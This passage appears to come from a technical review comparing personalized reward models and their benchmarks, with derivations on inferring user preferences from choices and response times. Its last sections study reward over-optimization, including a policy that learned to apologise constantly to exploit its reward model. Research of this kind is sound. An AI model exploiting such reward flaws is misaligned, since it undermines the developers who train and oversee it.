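Cai and colleagues tested MRM on data from real people, using the PRISM and Reddit TLDR datasets. PRISM contains conversations between language models and people from 75 countries. The test used 1,287 of these people, with about six conversations each. Reddit TLDR contains 40 annotators' judgments of summaries. The table shows accuracy for the half of users in each dataset who were left out of training.

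| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| MRM, same embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| MRM, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% |

With the same embeddings, MRM gained 0.7 and 1.2 points over a model that ignores who is asking. It gained about 20 points in the P-TTT experiments with two types of simulated users, which disagreed by design and never made mistakes. Real people agree about many answers and are less consistent about the rest, so any personalized model has less to gain.

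MRM's adaptation may also be coarser than its formula suggests. The experiments used Adam, a common optimizer whose first step moves every weight by nearly the same amount, regardless of the gradient's size. If Adam starts afresh for each user, a single step can only move each of the two weights up or down by about that amount, so MRM can distinguish only four kinds of user.

MRM's accuracy was 37.9% for the tenth of new PRISM users whose preferences it predicted worst. This is below chance, partly because the group was chosen after the test for having the lowest scores. With only about three test conversations per person, some scores would be low by luck. Giving difficult users extra weight in training raised the group's accuracy by only 0.7 points.

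### Writing a persona

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) turns a user's choices into a prompt that a person can read. A language model first guesses which answer the user preferred in each comparison and explains why. SynthesizeMe discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts held-back choices. The language model then writes a short persona from these explanations. With the persona in the prompt, SynthesizeMe runs ten more trials to select the most informative examples. The final prompt contains both the persona and the examples.

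The researchers tested this on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They kept only pairs on which five judges disagreed, so accuracy is low throughout. The judge in this table is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Added to the judge's prompt | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.69% | 54.35% |
| Persona | 53.70% | 53.84% |
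| Selected examples | 61.97% | 57.76% |
| Persona and selected examples | 61.97% | 56.99% |

The persona alone did not help here, so all of the gain came from the examples. They may have helped this judge because they were selected for their predictive value, whereas eight random examples hurt LLaVA's performance. Personas were more useful to a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Personas written with better instructions raised its accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.70% to 59.15%, and adding examples raised it to 61.62%.

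Each additional comparison from a user also helped, by about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena. But an ordinary classifier, trained on other data from the same two sources and given no information about the user, did better than every judge. The 70-billion-parameter version reached 71.48% and 63.50%, and adding personas raised these figures by less than a point. A developer who has plenty of data from the right population should probably start with such a classifier.

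### Training the summary writer

SynthesizeMe relies on a language model that already knows how to describe people. In PLUS, Nam and colleagues train the writer. A language model called the summarizer reads a user's past choices or conversations and writes a summary z, and a reward model then scores new answers with z in its input. The summarizer learns by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

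log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z))

A summary is therefore better the more it helps the reward model predict the user's choice. Training alternates between the summarizer and the reward model, so the reward model also learns to use the summaries. In a test with users who like either cats or dogs, an untrained summarizer wrote that one user preferred short, factual information, while the trained one wrote that the same user wanted to read about cats.

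The next table shows results for simulated UltraFeedback users and a reward model with half a billion parameters.

| Information about the user | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.12% | 53.53% |
| Past choices as text | 59.62% | 57.22% |
| Summary, untrained writer | 59.90% | 56.89% |
| Summary, trained writer | 69.40% | 62.10% |
| True preference stated in words | 69.10% | 70.60% |

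Training the model that writes the summaries mattered more than its general ability. GPT-4o's summaries gave only 59.30% and 60.80%, even with a reward model six times larger.

The last row separates two sources of error. With two types of user, PLUS did as well as a model that was given the preference, so its remaining mistakes came from judging the answers. With four types, it lost about 8 points because it did not always infer the user's preference correctly.

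PLUS also generalized to preferences not seen in training. After training on people who like cats or dogs, it was 93.67% accurate for people who like birds or rabbits, compared with 72.50% for a reward model that read the past choices directly. This suggests that the summarizer had learned to identify a person's favourite animal instead of memorizing cats and dogs, though a favourite animal is among the easiest preferences to put into words.

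PLUS predicted choices in new conversations with 62.9% accuracy for PRISM users it had seen in training, compared with 59.8% for a pooled model. It did poorly on users it had not seen. Nam and colleagues also gave GPT-4o PLUS's summaries of 308 new users, and the resulting answers beat GPT-4o's usual ones 72% of the time. However, the users did not compare the answers themselves. A reward model judged them, using what the users had said about themselves in a survey.

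PLUS did much worse in the P-TTT experiments, scoring about 52% with two types of user. The two versions of the task must differ, because a static model scored 58% in one and 50% in the other. Still, the 17-point gap between the two PLUS results is a reason to be careful with either figure.

### Reasoning from writing samples

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one sample of a user's writing and needs no comparisons from them. A generative reward model is given the sample and two candidate texts. It generates an analysis of tone, phrasing and structure, then scores how well each candidate matches the sample.

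To create training pairs for PersRM-R1, the researchers took a matching text from the same author or replaced up to six words of a sample with synonyms. The other text in each pair came from a different author or from a language model, which sometimes imitated the author's style. A larger model wrote sample analyses for PersRM-R1 to copy. Reinforcement learning then gave PersRM-R1 a reward of 1 for ranking a pair correctly, 0 for ranking it wrongly and −1 for a badly formatted output.

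The 7-billion-parameter PersRM-R1 was 93.8% accurate on news articles, 94.6% on a collection of emails and essays, and 92.3% on kinds of writing it wasn't trained on, such as blogs and chat logs. Its base model scored between 72% and 78%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored about 94% on all three tests without special training, so the main achievement is making a small model as good as a large one.

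The standard tests covered only five authors. If the researchers built the test pairs like the training pairs, some matching texts were near-copies of the sample and easy to recognise. Writing style also may not reliably show what someone wants to read. A person who sends two-line emails may still want a thorough explanation of a medical diagnosis.

### Stating the preference outright

If users know what they want, they can write it down and give it to a judge as a principle or rubric. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, provide the clearest evidence of how much this can help. (Their benchmark is separate from PersonalRewardBench, the dataset that Ryan and colleagues built.)

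The dataset contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each comes with a record of the user's earlier questions and a rubric of about five things the user wants from the answer. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" answer that met the rubric and a "rejected" answer that deliberately avoided it. Human raters gave the chosen answers more than 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the rubric and the rejected ones less than 1.5. The rejected answers still scored between 4.3 and 4.7 for general qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness.

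The best reward model tested was Gemini 3 Flash itself, with 72% to 76% accuracy depending on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% to 74% and GPT-5.1 scored 65% to 71%. These models received no information about the user, so their scores measure how often a general idea of quality agrees with a personal one, although Ma and colleagues present the results as a failure of personalization. The rejected answers were also slightly less helpful, so the models could also use helpfulness to identify the preferred ones.

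Adding the user's earlier questions to the input made the standard reward models less accurate. The researchers then trained a separate model to infer a rubric from those questions. Giving the reward models this inferred rubric restored their accuracy and often raised it above the original level. With the true rubric, Gemini 3 Flash was right 97.78% to 99.09% of the time. This is close to a best case, since Gemini 3 Flash had also written the answers, and the rubric had determined how they differed.

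Giving a reward model a user's stated preference doesn't guarantee that it will predict the user's choices correctly. In the PLUS experiments, a small reward model given an exact statement of what the user valued still got about 30% of pairs wrong. Users may also be unaware of their own preferences, as Ryan and colleagues point out, and a rule such as "keep it short" omits the exceptions that a person's choices would reveal.

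### Costs and readability

The methods differ most in where they spend their computation and in what a person can check afterwards.

| Method | Information needed | Work for a new user | Work for each answer | Readable? | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Reward Model | 12 to 130 examples per standard | Process the examples and select heads | One short question | No | Differences between examples |
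| MRM | About three conversations, or 50 pairs | One gradient step | One score from each base function | No | Anything outside the two functions |
| SynthesizeMe | About 5 to 15 pairs | Up to 20 trials on past choices | A written judgment with a long prompt | Yes | Little, if the examples stay in the prompt |
| PLUS | Past choices or conversations | One summary | One score with a short summary | Yes | Details missing from the summary |
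| PersRM-R1 | One to three writing samples | None | A written analysis | Yes, for each answer | Tastes that don't show in writing |
| Written rubric | A statement from the user | None | A score or judgment with the rubric | Yes | Preferences nobody has put into words |

For reinforcement learning, MRM and PLUS need much less compute than methods that generate written reasoning for every answer. Activation Reward Models also need little compute per answer, but selecting attention heads separately for a million users would take a lot, so they suit a standard that many people share, such as a correction for length bias. They also require access to a model's internals, so they can't be used with closed models such as GPT-4o.

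A readable description can still be wrong. PRISM users had said at the start what they wanted from a language model, so Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona matched its user's statement. Personas written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time and a randomly chosen user's about 46% of the time, so many were evidently vague enough to fit almost anyone. Users can at least see when a written persona is wrong and correct it, whereas nobody can tell from MRM's two weights whether they describe the right person.

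## What a set of demonstrations can reveal

If two standards would have led a user to make the same choices in the demonstrations, even a perfect reward model has to guess between them. Kobalczyk and colleagues calculated how often it would guess wrong in a simple case, and the error rate depends on how many of the demonstrations are conflicting pairs. With enough choices, though, ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's preferences. Sun and colleagues argue that choices alone can never be enough to adapt to unfamiliar people, but their proof covers only one simple type of model.

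### The best possible guess from one comparison

In the model that Kobalczyk and colleagues studied, every answer has a helpfulness score and an honesty score. Half the users always choose the more helpful answer, and the other half the more honest one. Both scores are normally distributed with the same variance, and their correlation is ρ. An ideal judge knows all this, sees one user choose between two random answers, and guesses the user's type.

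If the chosen answer is more helpful but less honest, the user must value helpfulness. If it is both more helpful and more honest, either type of user would have chosen it, so the judge can only guess at random. The error rate is therefore half the probability that one answer beats the other on both helpfulness and honesty.

To find that probability, plot the difference in helpfulness against the difference in honesty, and rescale the graph so that the distribution is circular. The cases in which the first answer wins on both scores form a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ). The cases in which it loses on both form an equal wedge on the opposite side. Half of the two wedges together is one wedge, so the error rate is that wedge's share of the full circle:

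error = (π/2 + arcsin(ρ)) / (2π) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

The paper covers only one comparison, but the formula extends to N independent comparisons. The judge has to guess only if none of the N pairs conflicts, so the error is ½(1 − c)ᴺ, where c is the share of conflicting pairs.

| Correlation ρ | Conflicting pairs | Error after 1 comparison | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
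| 0 | 50% | 25% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 37% | 16% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In real data, the correlation between helpfulness and honesty is probably closer to 0.7 than to zero, since helpful answers tend to be honest too. At a correlation of 1, no number of comparisons can identify the user's type. This does no harm as long as the two qualities always go together, but the judge will lack the information to score a later answer that is helpful but dishonest.

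These are best cases because the simulated users never make mistakes. If users picked the wrong answer 10% of the time, one conflicting pair would identify their type with only 90% confidence.

### Fewer conflicting pairs

Kobalczyk and colleagues compared their reward model, NP-BTL, with the ideal judge. They trained four versions on simulated scores, with conflicting pairs making up 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the data, and gave each version one demonstration at test time. All four came close to the ideal judge's error rate, but versions trained on fewer conflicting pairs made more errors.

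The effect of the training data was clearer with real chatbot answers from UltraFeedback. The researchers trained three versions on equally large datasets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the pairs conflicted. They tested all three on conflicting target pairs and varied the share of conflicting pairs among the demonstrations. Accuracy fell for every version as that share fell, and the version trained on 50% conflicting pairs did significantly worse than the other two.

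Conflicting pairs therefore matter in training as well as in the context set, because a model can learn to predict the labels of other pairs without knowing anything about the user. The version at 50% trained on both fewer conflicting target pairs and less informative demonstrations, so either or both could have caused its poor result.

### Choosing demonstrations

A developer can learn more by choosing pairs of answers that would rank differently under different plausible standards. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a user cares more about brevity or accuracy. If the shorter answer is also more accurate, the user's choice doesn't show which matters more to them. Comparing a short answer that contains a mistake with a long, correct one would be much more useful.

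A pair helps identify a user's type only if the types tend to choose differently, however uncertain the user's choice is. Suppose a reward model considers two types of user equally likely and gives answer A a 50% chance of winning in each of two pairs. On the first pair, both types are indifferent, so the user's choice doesn't change the model's estimate of their type. On the second, one type picks A 90% of the time and the other picks B 90% of the time, so the choice raises the model's confidence about the user's type from 50% to 90%.

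Expected information gain measures this difference. It is the judge's uncertainty about the user's choice minus the uncertainty that would remain if the user's type were known. For the first pair it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and for the second it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) uses this measure to choose a few screen designs for each new user to compare. The comparisons are meant to show which earlier users the new user most resembles, and the system then predicts the new user's choices from theirs. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) represents a user by weights on shared reward functions, as MRM does, and selects the pair whose predicted outcome could change most, given what is still unknown about the weights.

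Both methods can only choose among possibilities they already represent. If no earlier user wanted every claim hedged, and no reward function measures hedging, neither method would test for that preference. The number of possibilities also sets a minimum number of questions, because each answer can at best halve the possibilities that remain. With ten yes-or-no differences in taste, even a user who never makes mistakes would have to judge at least ten well-chosen pairs.

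How much a comparison reveals depends partly on how different the two answers are. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, point out that people give ambiguous, low-confidence responses when two items are nearly identical or have nothing in common. Their method accounts for this and constructs the most informative pair directly instead of evaluating every pair in a large pool. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) adds that a choice between options of very unequal value reveals little about how strong the preference is.

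The best pair therefore depends on what the developer is trying to learn. A clear conflict is best for finding out which of two qualities matters more to a user. To find out how much more, the developer needs close calls. For example, the first pair could set a minor correction against 50 extra words, and later pairs could raise the number of words until the user switches to the shorter answer. (None of this helps a reward model that ignores labels, as the text-based models in the flip test mostly did.)

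### The argument that choices are not enough

Sun and colleagues claim that adapting to unseen people from binary choices is fundamentally impossible, even with unlimited data and an expressive transformer. Their argument starts from a standard model of preference. Each answer has a known list of features, such as its accuracy and brevity, and the vector θ lists how much a user values each one. Write d for the features of answer A minus those of answer B, and let z be +1 if the user chooses A and −1 if the user chooses B. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

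P(z = +1) = σ(dᵀθ)

The reward model in the proof is a stripped-down transformer with a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the nonlinear step in ordinary attention. It reduces the N demonstrations to one average:

m = (1/N) Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

For instance, if a user usually picks the shorter answer, the entry for brevity in m is positive. The model predicts the next choice as σ(mᵀU d), where U is a weight matrix trained once and shared by all users.

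With more and more demonstrations, m approaches the user's preference moment:

μ(θ) = E[z d] = E[tanh(½dᵀθ) d]

The function tanh(½dᵀθ) is the average value of z for a given pair, and it levels off at 1 or −1 as preferences get stronger. Predicting every probability correctly would require Uᵀμ(θ) = θ for every user. But μ(θ) levels off while θ can keep growing, and no single matrix can correct for this for every user. Sun and colleagues also prove that the training loss has a unique minimum, so poor optimization does not explain the error.

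The proof uses the simplest case, with one feature and a difference d that is either +1 or −1. The preference moment is then tanh(θ/2), and U would have to equal θ/tanh(θ/2), which is about 2.2 for a user with θ = 1 and 8.0 for a user with θ = 8. The proof assumes a population whose preference moments are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Training on this population would find a U of about 2.6 (solved numerically), which gives the following predictions for a pair with d = +1.

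| θ | μ(θ) | True probability of choosing A | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 0.762 | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 4 | 0.964 | 98.2% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 0.999 | over 99.9% | 93.1% |

The predicted probability never gets above about 93%, even for a user who is practically certain to choose A. But the model favours the right answer for every user in the table, so its pairwise accuracy would be as high as possible. The theorem shows that some probabilities are wrong, which is a much weaker result than showing that the model fails to identify what people prefer.

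### What the theorem leaves open

Sun and colleagues suggest that binary choices may not distinguish people with different preferences. But they also assume that the features have full rank, meaning that no weighted combination of the features is the same for both answers in every pair. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that this assumption rules out the problem.

Take two users, θ₁ and θ₂, and write a₁ = dᵀθ₁ and a₂ = dᵀθ₂ for the strength of their preferences on a given pair. Then

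(μ(θ₁) − μ(θ₂))ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₂) = E[(tanh(a₁/2) − tanh(a₂/2))(a₁ − a₂)]

Because tanh always increases, the two factors on the right have the same sign, and their product is positive whenever a₁ and a₂ differ. Full rank ensures that they differ on some pairs. The left side is therefore positive, so two different users cannot have the same preference moment. (In other words, μ(θ) is the gradient of a strictly convex function, E[2 log cosh(½dᵀθ)], and such a gradient never takes the same value twice.)

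Logistic regression can recover θ in practice. It finds the θ that solves

(1/N) Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ = (1/N) Σⱼ tanh(½dⱼᵀθ) dⱼ

The left side is m, the same average that the linear-attention model computes. Logistic regression then inverts the curve correctly, while the linear model approximates the inverse with a fixed matrix. The theorem therefore describes a limit on how this particular model uses the demonstrations, not on the information in the labels.

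*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* states a theorem that logistic regression on choices alone converges to a constant multiple of θ, which ranks the answers the same way θ does. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a reward model that adapts to an unknown user from a few dozen ranked pairs, even if nobody in the training data had the same preferences. With very few demonstrations, some θ may fit every choice perfectly, in which case logistic regression can produce infinite weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* avoids this by penalizing large weights.

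Transformers may be able to do what the linear model cannot. Sun and colleagues cite constructions in which transformers carry out gradient descent and more advanced optimization methods on the examples in their input. These constructions do not establish whether ordinary training would lead a reward model to do this for preferences.

Even the linear model can sometimes rank every pair correctly. Suppose that the feature differences follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. A standard result called Stein's lemma then gives

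μ(θ) = c(θ) Σθ

where c(θ) is a positive number. If U = Σ⁻¹, the model predicts σ(c(θ) dᵀθ). Since c(θ) is positive, the model always favours the answer that the user prefers, although it misstates the probability. This argument, too, goes beyond the paper, and it requires training to find a multiple of Σ⁻¹. Training does so if the users' preferences point equally in all directions once the features have been rescaled to be uncorrelated and equally variable, but it may not otherwise.

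With other kinds of features, the linear model can favour the wrong answer. Suppose a user has weights of 8 on accuracy and 4 on brevity, and the answers in each demonstration differ by one unit in only one of these qualities. The user almost always picks the better answer, so the entries in μ(θ) are proportional to 0.999 and 0.964, and the two qualities look almost equally important. Now suppose answer A is one unit more accurate than B but 1.5 units less brief. The user's weights give A an advantage of 8 − 1.5 × 4 = 2, so the user would pick A with probability 88%. With U = Σ⁻¹, the linear model gives A an advantage proportional to 0.999 − 1.5 × 0.964, which is negative, so it favours B. Demonstrations that force a choice between accuracy and brevity would have revealed the difference between the weights much sooner, both for the linear model and for logistic regression.

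### Response time as a measure of strength

Although choices contain enough information in principle, they can be a slow way to measure strong preferences. If a user picks A with probability p, the information one choice carries about the preference's strength is proportional to p(1 − p). That information is 11 times smaller at a strength of 4 than at a strength of 1, and almost 600 times smaller at a strength of 8. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that the error of estimates based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the true weights.

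The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose is to record how long each choice takes, because people usually decide faster when their preference is stronger. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which treats a decision as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average speed v = dᵀθ. The person chooses A when it reaches ½ and B when it reaches −½. The average choice and the average decision time t are

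E[z] = tanh(v/2)

E[t] = tanh(v/2) / (2v)

Dividing the first by the second removes the curve:

v = ½ E[z]/E[t]

| Preference strength v | Average choice | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.120 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.062 |

As preference strength rises from 4 to 8, the average choice z barely changes, but the average decision time t falls by almost half. If the linear model uses z/t instead of z, its summary of the demonstrations approaches 2Σθ. The matrix U = Σ⁻¹ then recovers the right preferences for any user, including users unlike those in the training data.

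Σ describes the pairs used in training, so a new user's demonstrations have to come from the same distribution. A developer who deliberately picked conflicting pairs would break this condition. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem, because it uses the actual feature differences in the demonstrations.

The second is that the formula needs averages. One person's single choice gives one z and one t, and the average of z/t is not the same as the average of z divided by the average of t. Sun and colleagues therefore average each comparison over several annotators who share the same preferences. But repeated choices reveal preference strength even without response times. If 98 out of 100 such annotators pick A, the Bradley–Terry model implies a strength of about 4.

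Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, avoided the second problem by deriving a function of the response time that, multiplied by the choice, gives an unbiased estimate of v from a single decision. The function depends on how much evidence people wait for before deciding, which their method estimates from the whole group's response times.

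Echenique and colleagues want to estimate the average preference of many anonymous people who each make one choice, rather than adapt to one known person. Choices alone cannot always identify that average, as the example of the college-admissions chatbot showed, and response times supply the missing information. They tested the method on data from 98 people who chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity between the estimated and actual average preferences was about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 without response times.

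### Experiments on unseen people

Sun and colleagues first tested their method on simulated users. The training users came from two preference clusters, and the unseen users came from a third. The researchers trained a linear-attention model and GPT-2, a full transformer with 124 million parameters.

| Model | Familiar users, choices only | Familiar users, with time | Unseen users, choices only | Unseen users, with time |
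|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 93.6% | 87.8% | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2 | 92.5% | 90.5% | 69.4% | 87.5% |

Response times greatly improved accuracy for unseen users but reduced it slightly for familiar ones. The researchers think the results confirm that binary choices contain too little information. However, the theorem is about probabilities, and the rankings in its one-feature example are perfect, so it does not predict a 15-point loss of accuracy. It also does not cover GPT-2.

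The models may instead have become too specialized to the training users. With choices only, the best U depends on which users are in the training data, and a matrix suited to two clusters may rank answers badly for a third. With response times, the best U approaches Σ⁻¹ for any training users. Overspecialization would also explain why response times did not help with familiar users, for whom specialization helps. Running logistic regression on the same demonstrations would test this explanation. If the regression did well on the unseen users, the choices must have contained enough information.

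In the second experiment, 42 people made real decisions about food, each answering between 60 and 200 questions. Each option was a pair of foods, one of which the participant would receive at random. The features came from the participants' earlier ratings of each food. The researchers trained GPT-2 on most of the participants and treated a small group of the others as an unseen type of person.

| Demonstrations | Familiar people, choices only | Familiar people, with time | Unseen people, choices only | Unseen people, with time |
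|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.6% | 63.3% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 67.9% | 68.1% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 71.0% | 63.1% | 70.5% |

With 16 demonstrations, adding response times raised accuracy for unseen people by 7.4 points and almost closed the gap with familiar people. With choices alone, accuracy for unseen people was still well above chance and rose by 5 points between 4 and 16 demonstrations.

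### Timing choices between long answers

People can take in a picture of a snack at a glance, but reading a pair of 400-word answers takes more than three minutes at 240 words a minute. The time spent weighing the answers is a small part of the total and is hard to separate from the reading. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time before a decision begins as constant for images, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks. Their experiments used simulated response times and no chatbot answers. Online annotators may also stop to check their phones, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* lists such varying attention as a limitation.

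According to Echenique and colleagues, standard preference datasets for language models do not include response times. MultiPref, which contains comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 crowdworkers, does include them. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used it in *ResponseRank* to train reward models to predict larger score differences for choices that annotators made faster. They compared times only within each annotator's own work, so that slow readers would not seem to have weak preferences. Response time still was not a useful sign of preference strength, possibly because the annotators also had to rate and explain their preferences, which added to the recorded times.

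Agreement between annotators worked better as a measure of preference strength. Using it, Kaufmann and colleagues raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 points over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But agreement measures how widely people share a preference, so it cannot show how strongly a particular user holds it. Asking annotators whether each preference was clear or slight could be done with a single user, but in this experiment it improved accuracy by only 0.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

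## Adaptable reward models as a training signal

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, not just a winner in each pair. It trains a language model, called the policy, to produce high-scoring answers, including ones the reward model overrates. Hong and colleagues trained a policy on math problems using ICRM as the reward, and it did slightly better than policies trained with two other rewards. But the experiment was small and did not test whether different demonstrations produce different policies. If they do, anyone who chooses the demonstrations can change what the policy learns.

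### A score for a single answer

Hong and colleagues trained their policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO turns each answer's reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores work well here because adding a constant to every score for a prompt shifts the group mean by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged.

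To get a single reward for each answer, Hong and colleagues multiply ICRM's utility u by its confidence s, which they first make positive:

R(x, y, C) = Softplus(s) × u

They describe this score as a heuristic. The utility is meant to give the direction of the preference, and the confidence is meant to reflect how strong the evidence in the demonstrations is.

Multiplying by the confidence creates a problem (this analysis is not in the ICRM paper). Adding a constant to both answers' utilities never changes ICRM's pairwise prediction, but it can change which answer gets the higher reward. This can happen, for example, if Softplus(s) is 1 for answer A and 3 for answer B, and A's utility is 0.5 higher.

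| Constant added | u for A | u for B | P(A over B) | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 62% | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 10.5 | 62% | 11 | 31.5 |

In the last two rows, GRPO would make B more likely even though ICRM predicts that A is better. ICRM's loss depends only on the difference between the utilities, so it doesn't determine which row applies.

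The confidence can affect training only when it differs between answers to the same prompt, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes any common factor. The arbitrary constant also matters only in that case. Subtracting the group's average utility before multiplying by the confidence would remove the constant. Using u alone would be even simpler, and a training run that did so would show whether the confidence adds anything.

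### The mathematics experiment

Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on math problems, in batches of 64 problems with eight answers each. ICRM's context set contained eight pairs from RM-Bench's Math domain, each with a correct solution labeled "chosen" and an incorrect one labeled "rejected". None of these pairs came from the training problems.

The researchers compared ICRM with a static Bradley–Terry model and with a verifier, a program that checks the final answer against the known one. They tested the policies on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

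| Reward | Reward model's backbone | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 37.2% |
| Exact-match verifier | – | 50.4% |
| Static Bradley–Terry model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 51.4% |
| ICRM, λ = 0.5 | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 50.2% |
| ICRM, λ = 0.1 | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 53.8% |

ICRM with λ = 0.1 beat the Bradley–Terry model by 2.4 points, or 12 of the 500 problems. The choice of problems alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2.2 points, and variation between training runs would add to that. The two versions of ICRM differ by 3.6 points, which is more than the better version's lead over either alternative.

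The difference in how well the two versions recognised correct answers does not easily explain that large gap. On the untrained policy's answers, the correlation between reward scores and correctness was 0.691 for λ = 0.1, 0.685 for λ = 0.5 and 0.663 for the Bradley–Terry model.

The reward models learned from the same preference data but had different backbones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ICRM's training method from that of Qwen3's existing mathematical ability. A fairer baseline would be the Bradley–Terry model that Hong and colleagues trained on Qwen3-4B with demonstrations for their ablation.

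One possible reason a reward model can beat a program that checks the answers is that the program gives the same reward to all eight answers when they are all wrong. Every advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from that problem. A reward model can still give a higher reward to the solution that came closest.

Even a clear win would be weak evidence of adaptation, because all the ICRM runs used demonstrations of correctness, a standard that static reward models already follow fairly well. A more relevant experiment would be to train two policies on the same prompts, one with demonstrations that favour short answers and one with demonstrations that favour thorough ones, and ask people with each preference to judge the results.

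### Accuracy and training results

Most of the evidence for adaptable reward models is pairwise accuracy, which may not predict how well they work in training. Ma and colleagues tested whether accuracy predicts performance, using six static reward models. They used each model to train a small policy by reinforcement learning and, separately, to pick the best of 16 answers from an untrained policy. A larger language model then graded the answers against each user's rubric.

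The reward models' ranking by accuracy correlated at 0.37 with their ranking by training results and at 0.26 with their ranking at picking answers. Ma and colleagues consider this good evidence for their benchmark because the correlations were higher than for two older test sets. But with only six models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily occur by chance.

### How over-optimization develops

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail when used to train a policy, because the policy gradually moves toward answers unlike those in the preference data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives a simple example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy began apologising persistently, and training collapsed.

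Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization without paying for huge numbers of human judgments. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the true standard. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy models on most of them. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

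The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new answers and the original policy's, and α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 148 answers, and the gain falls back to zero at d = 4. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

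More preference data improved the gold scores and reduced over-optimization. But a penalty for moving away from the original policy did not raise the gold score at any given distance from that policy. The penalty acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Over-optimization also occurs with newer algorithms. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies with a variant of GRPO on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. With a separate model as the judge, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters beat human-written answers 37.8% of the time before training and 26.9% afterwards, while a larger policy fell from 47.9% to 42.3%. The damage depends on the task, since the same algorithm helped both policies a great deal on summarization.

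Ono and colleagues attribute much of the problem to advantages with the wrong sign, which make a bad answer more likely instead of less. As one policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's accuracy on that policy's answers fell toward 50%. They therefore gave less weight to any answer whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model's head, and sometimes reversed the answer's effect. This raised the two AlpacaFarm results to 48.6% and 50.8%. ICRM's product score can produce wrong signs even when its pairwise predictions are right, as in the example with answers A and B.

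### How much a few comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully be optimized with M preference comparisons. In their model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The largest possible improvement is roughly

σ√(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

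where K is the KL divergence from the original policy and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

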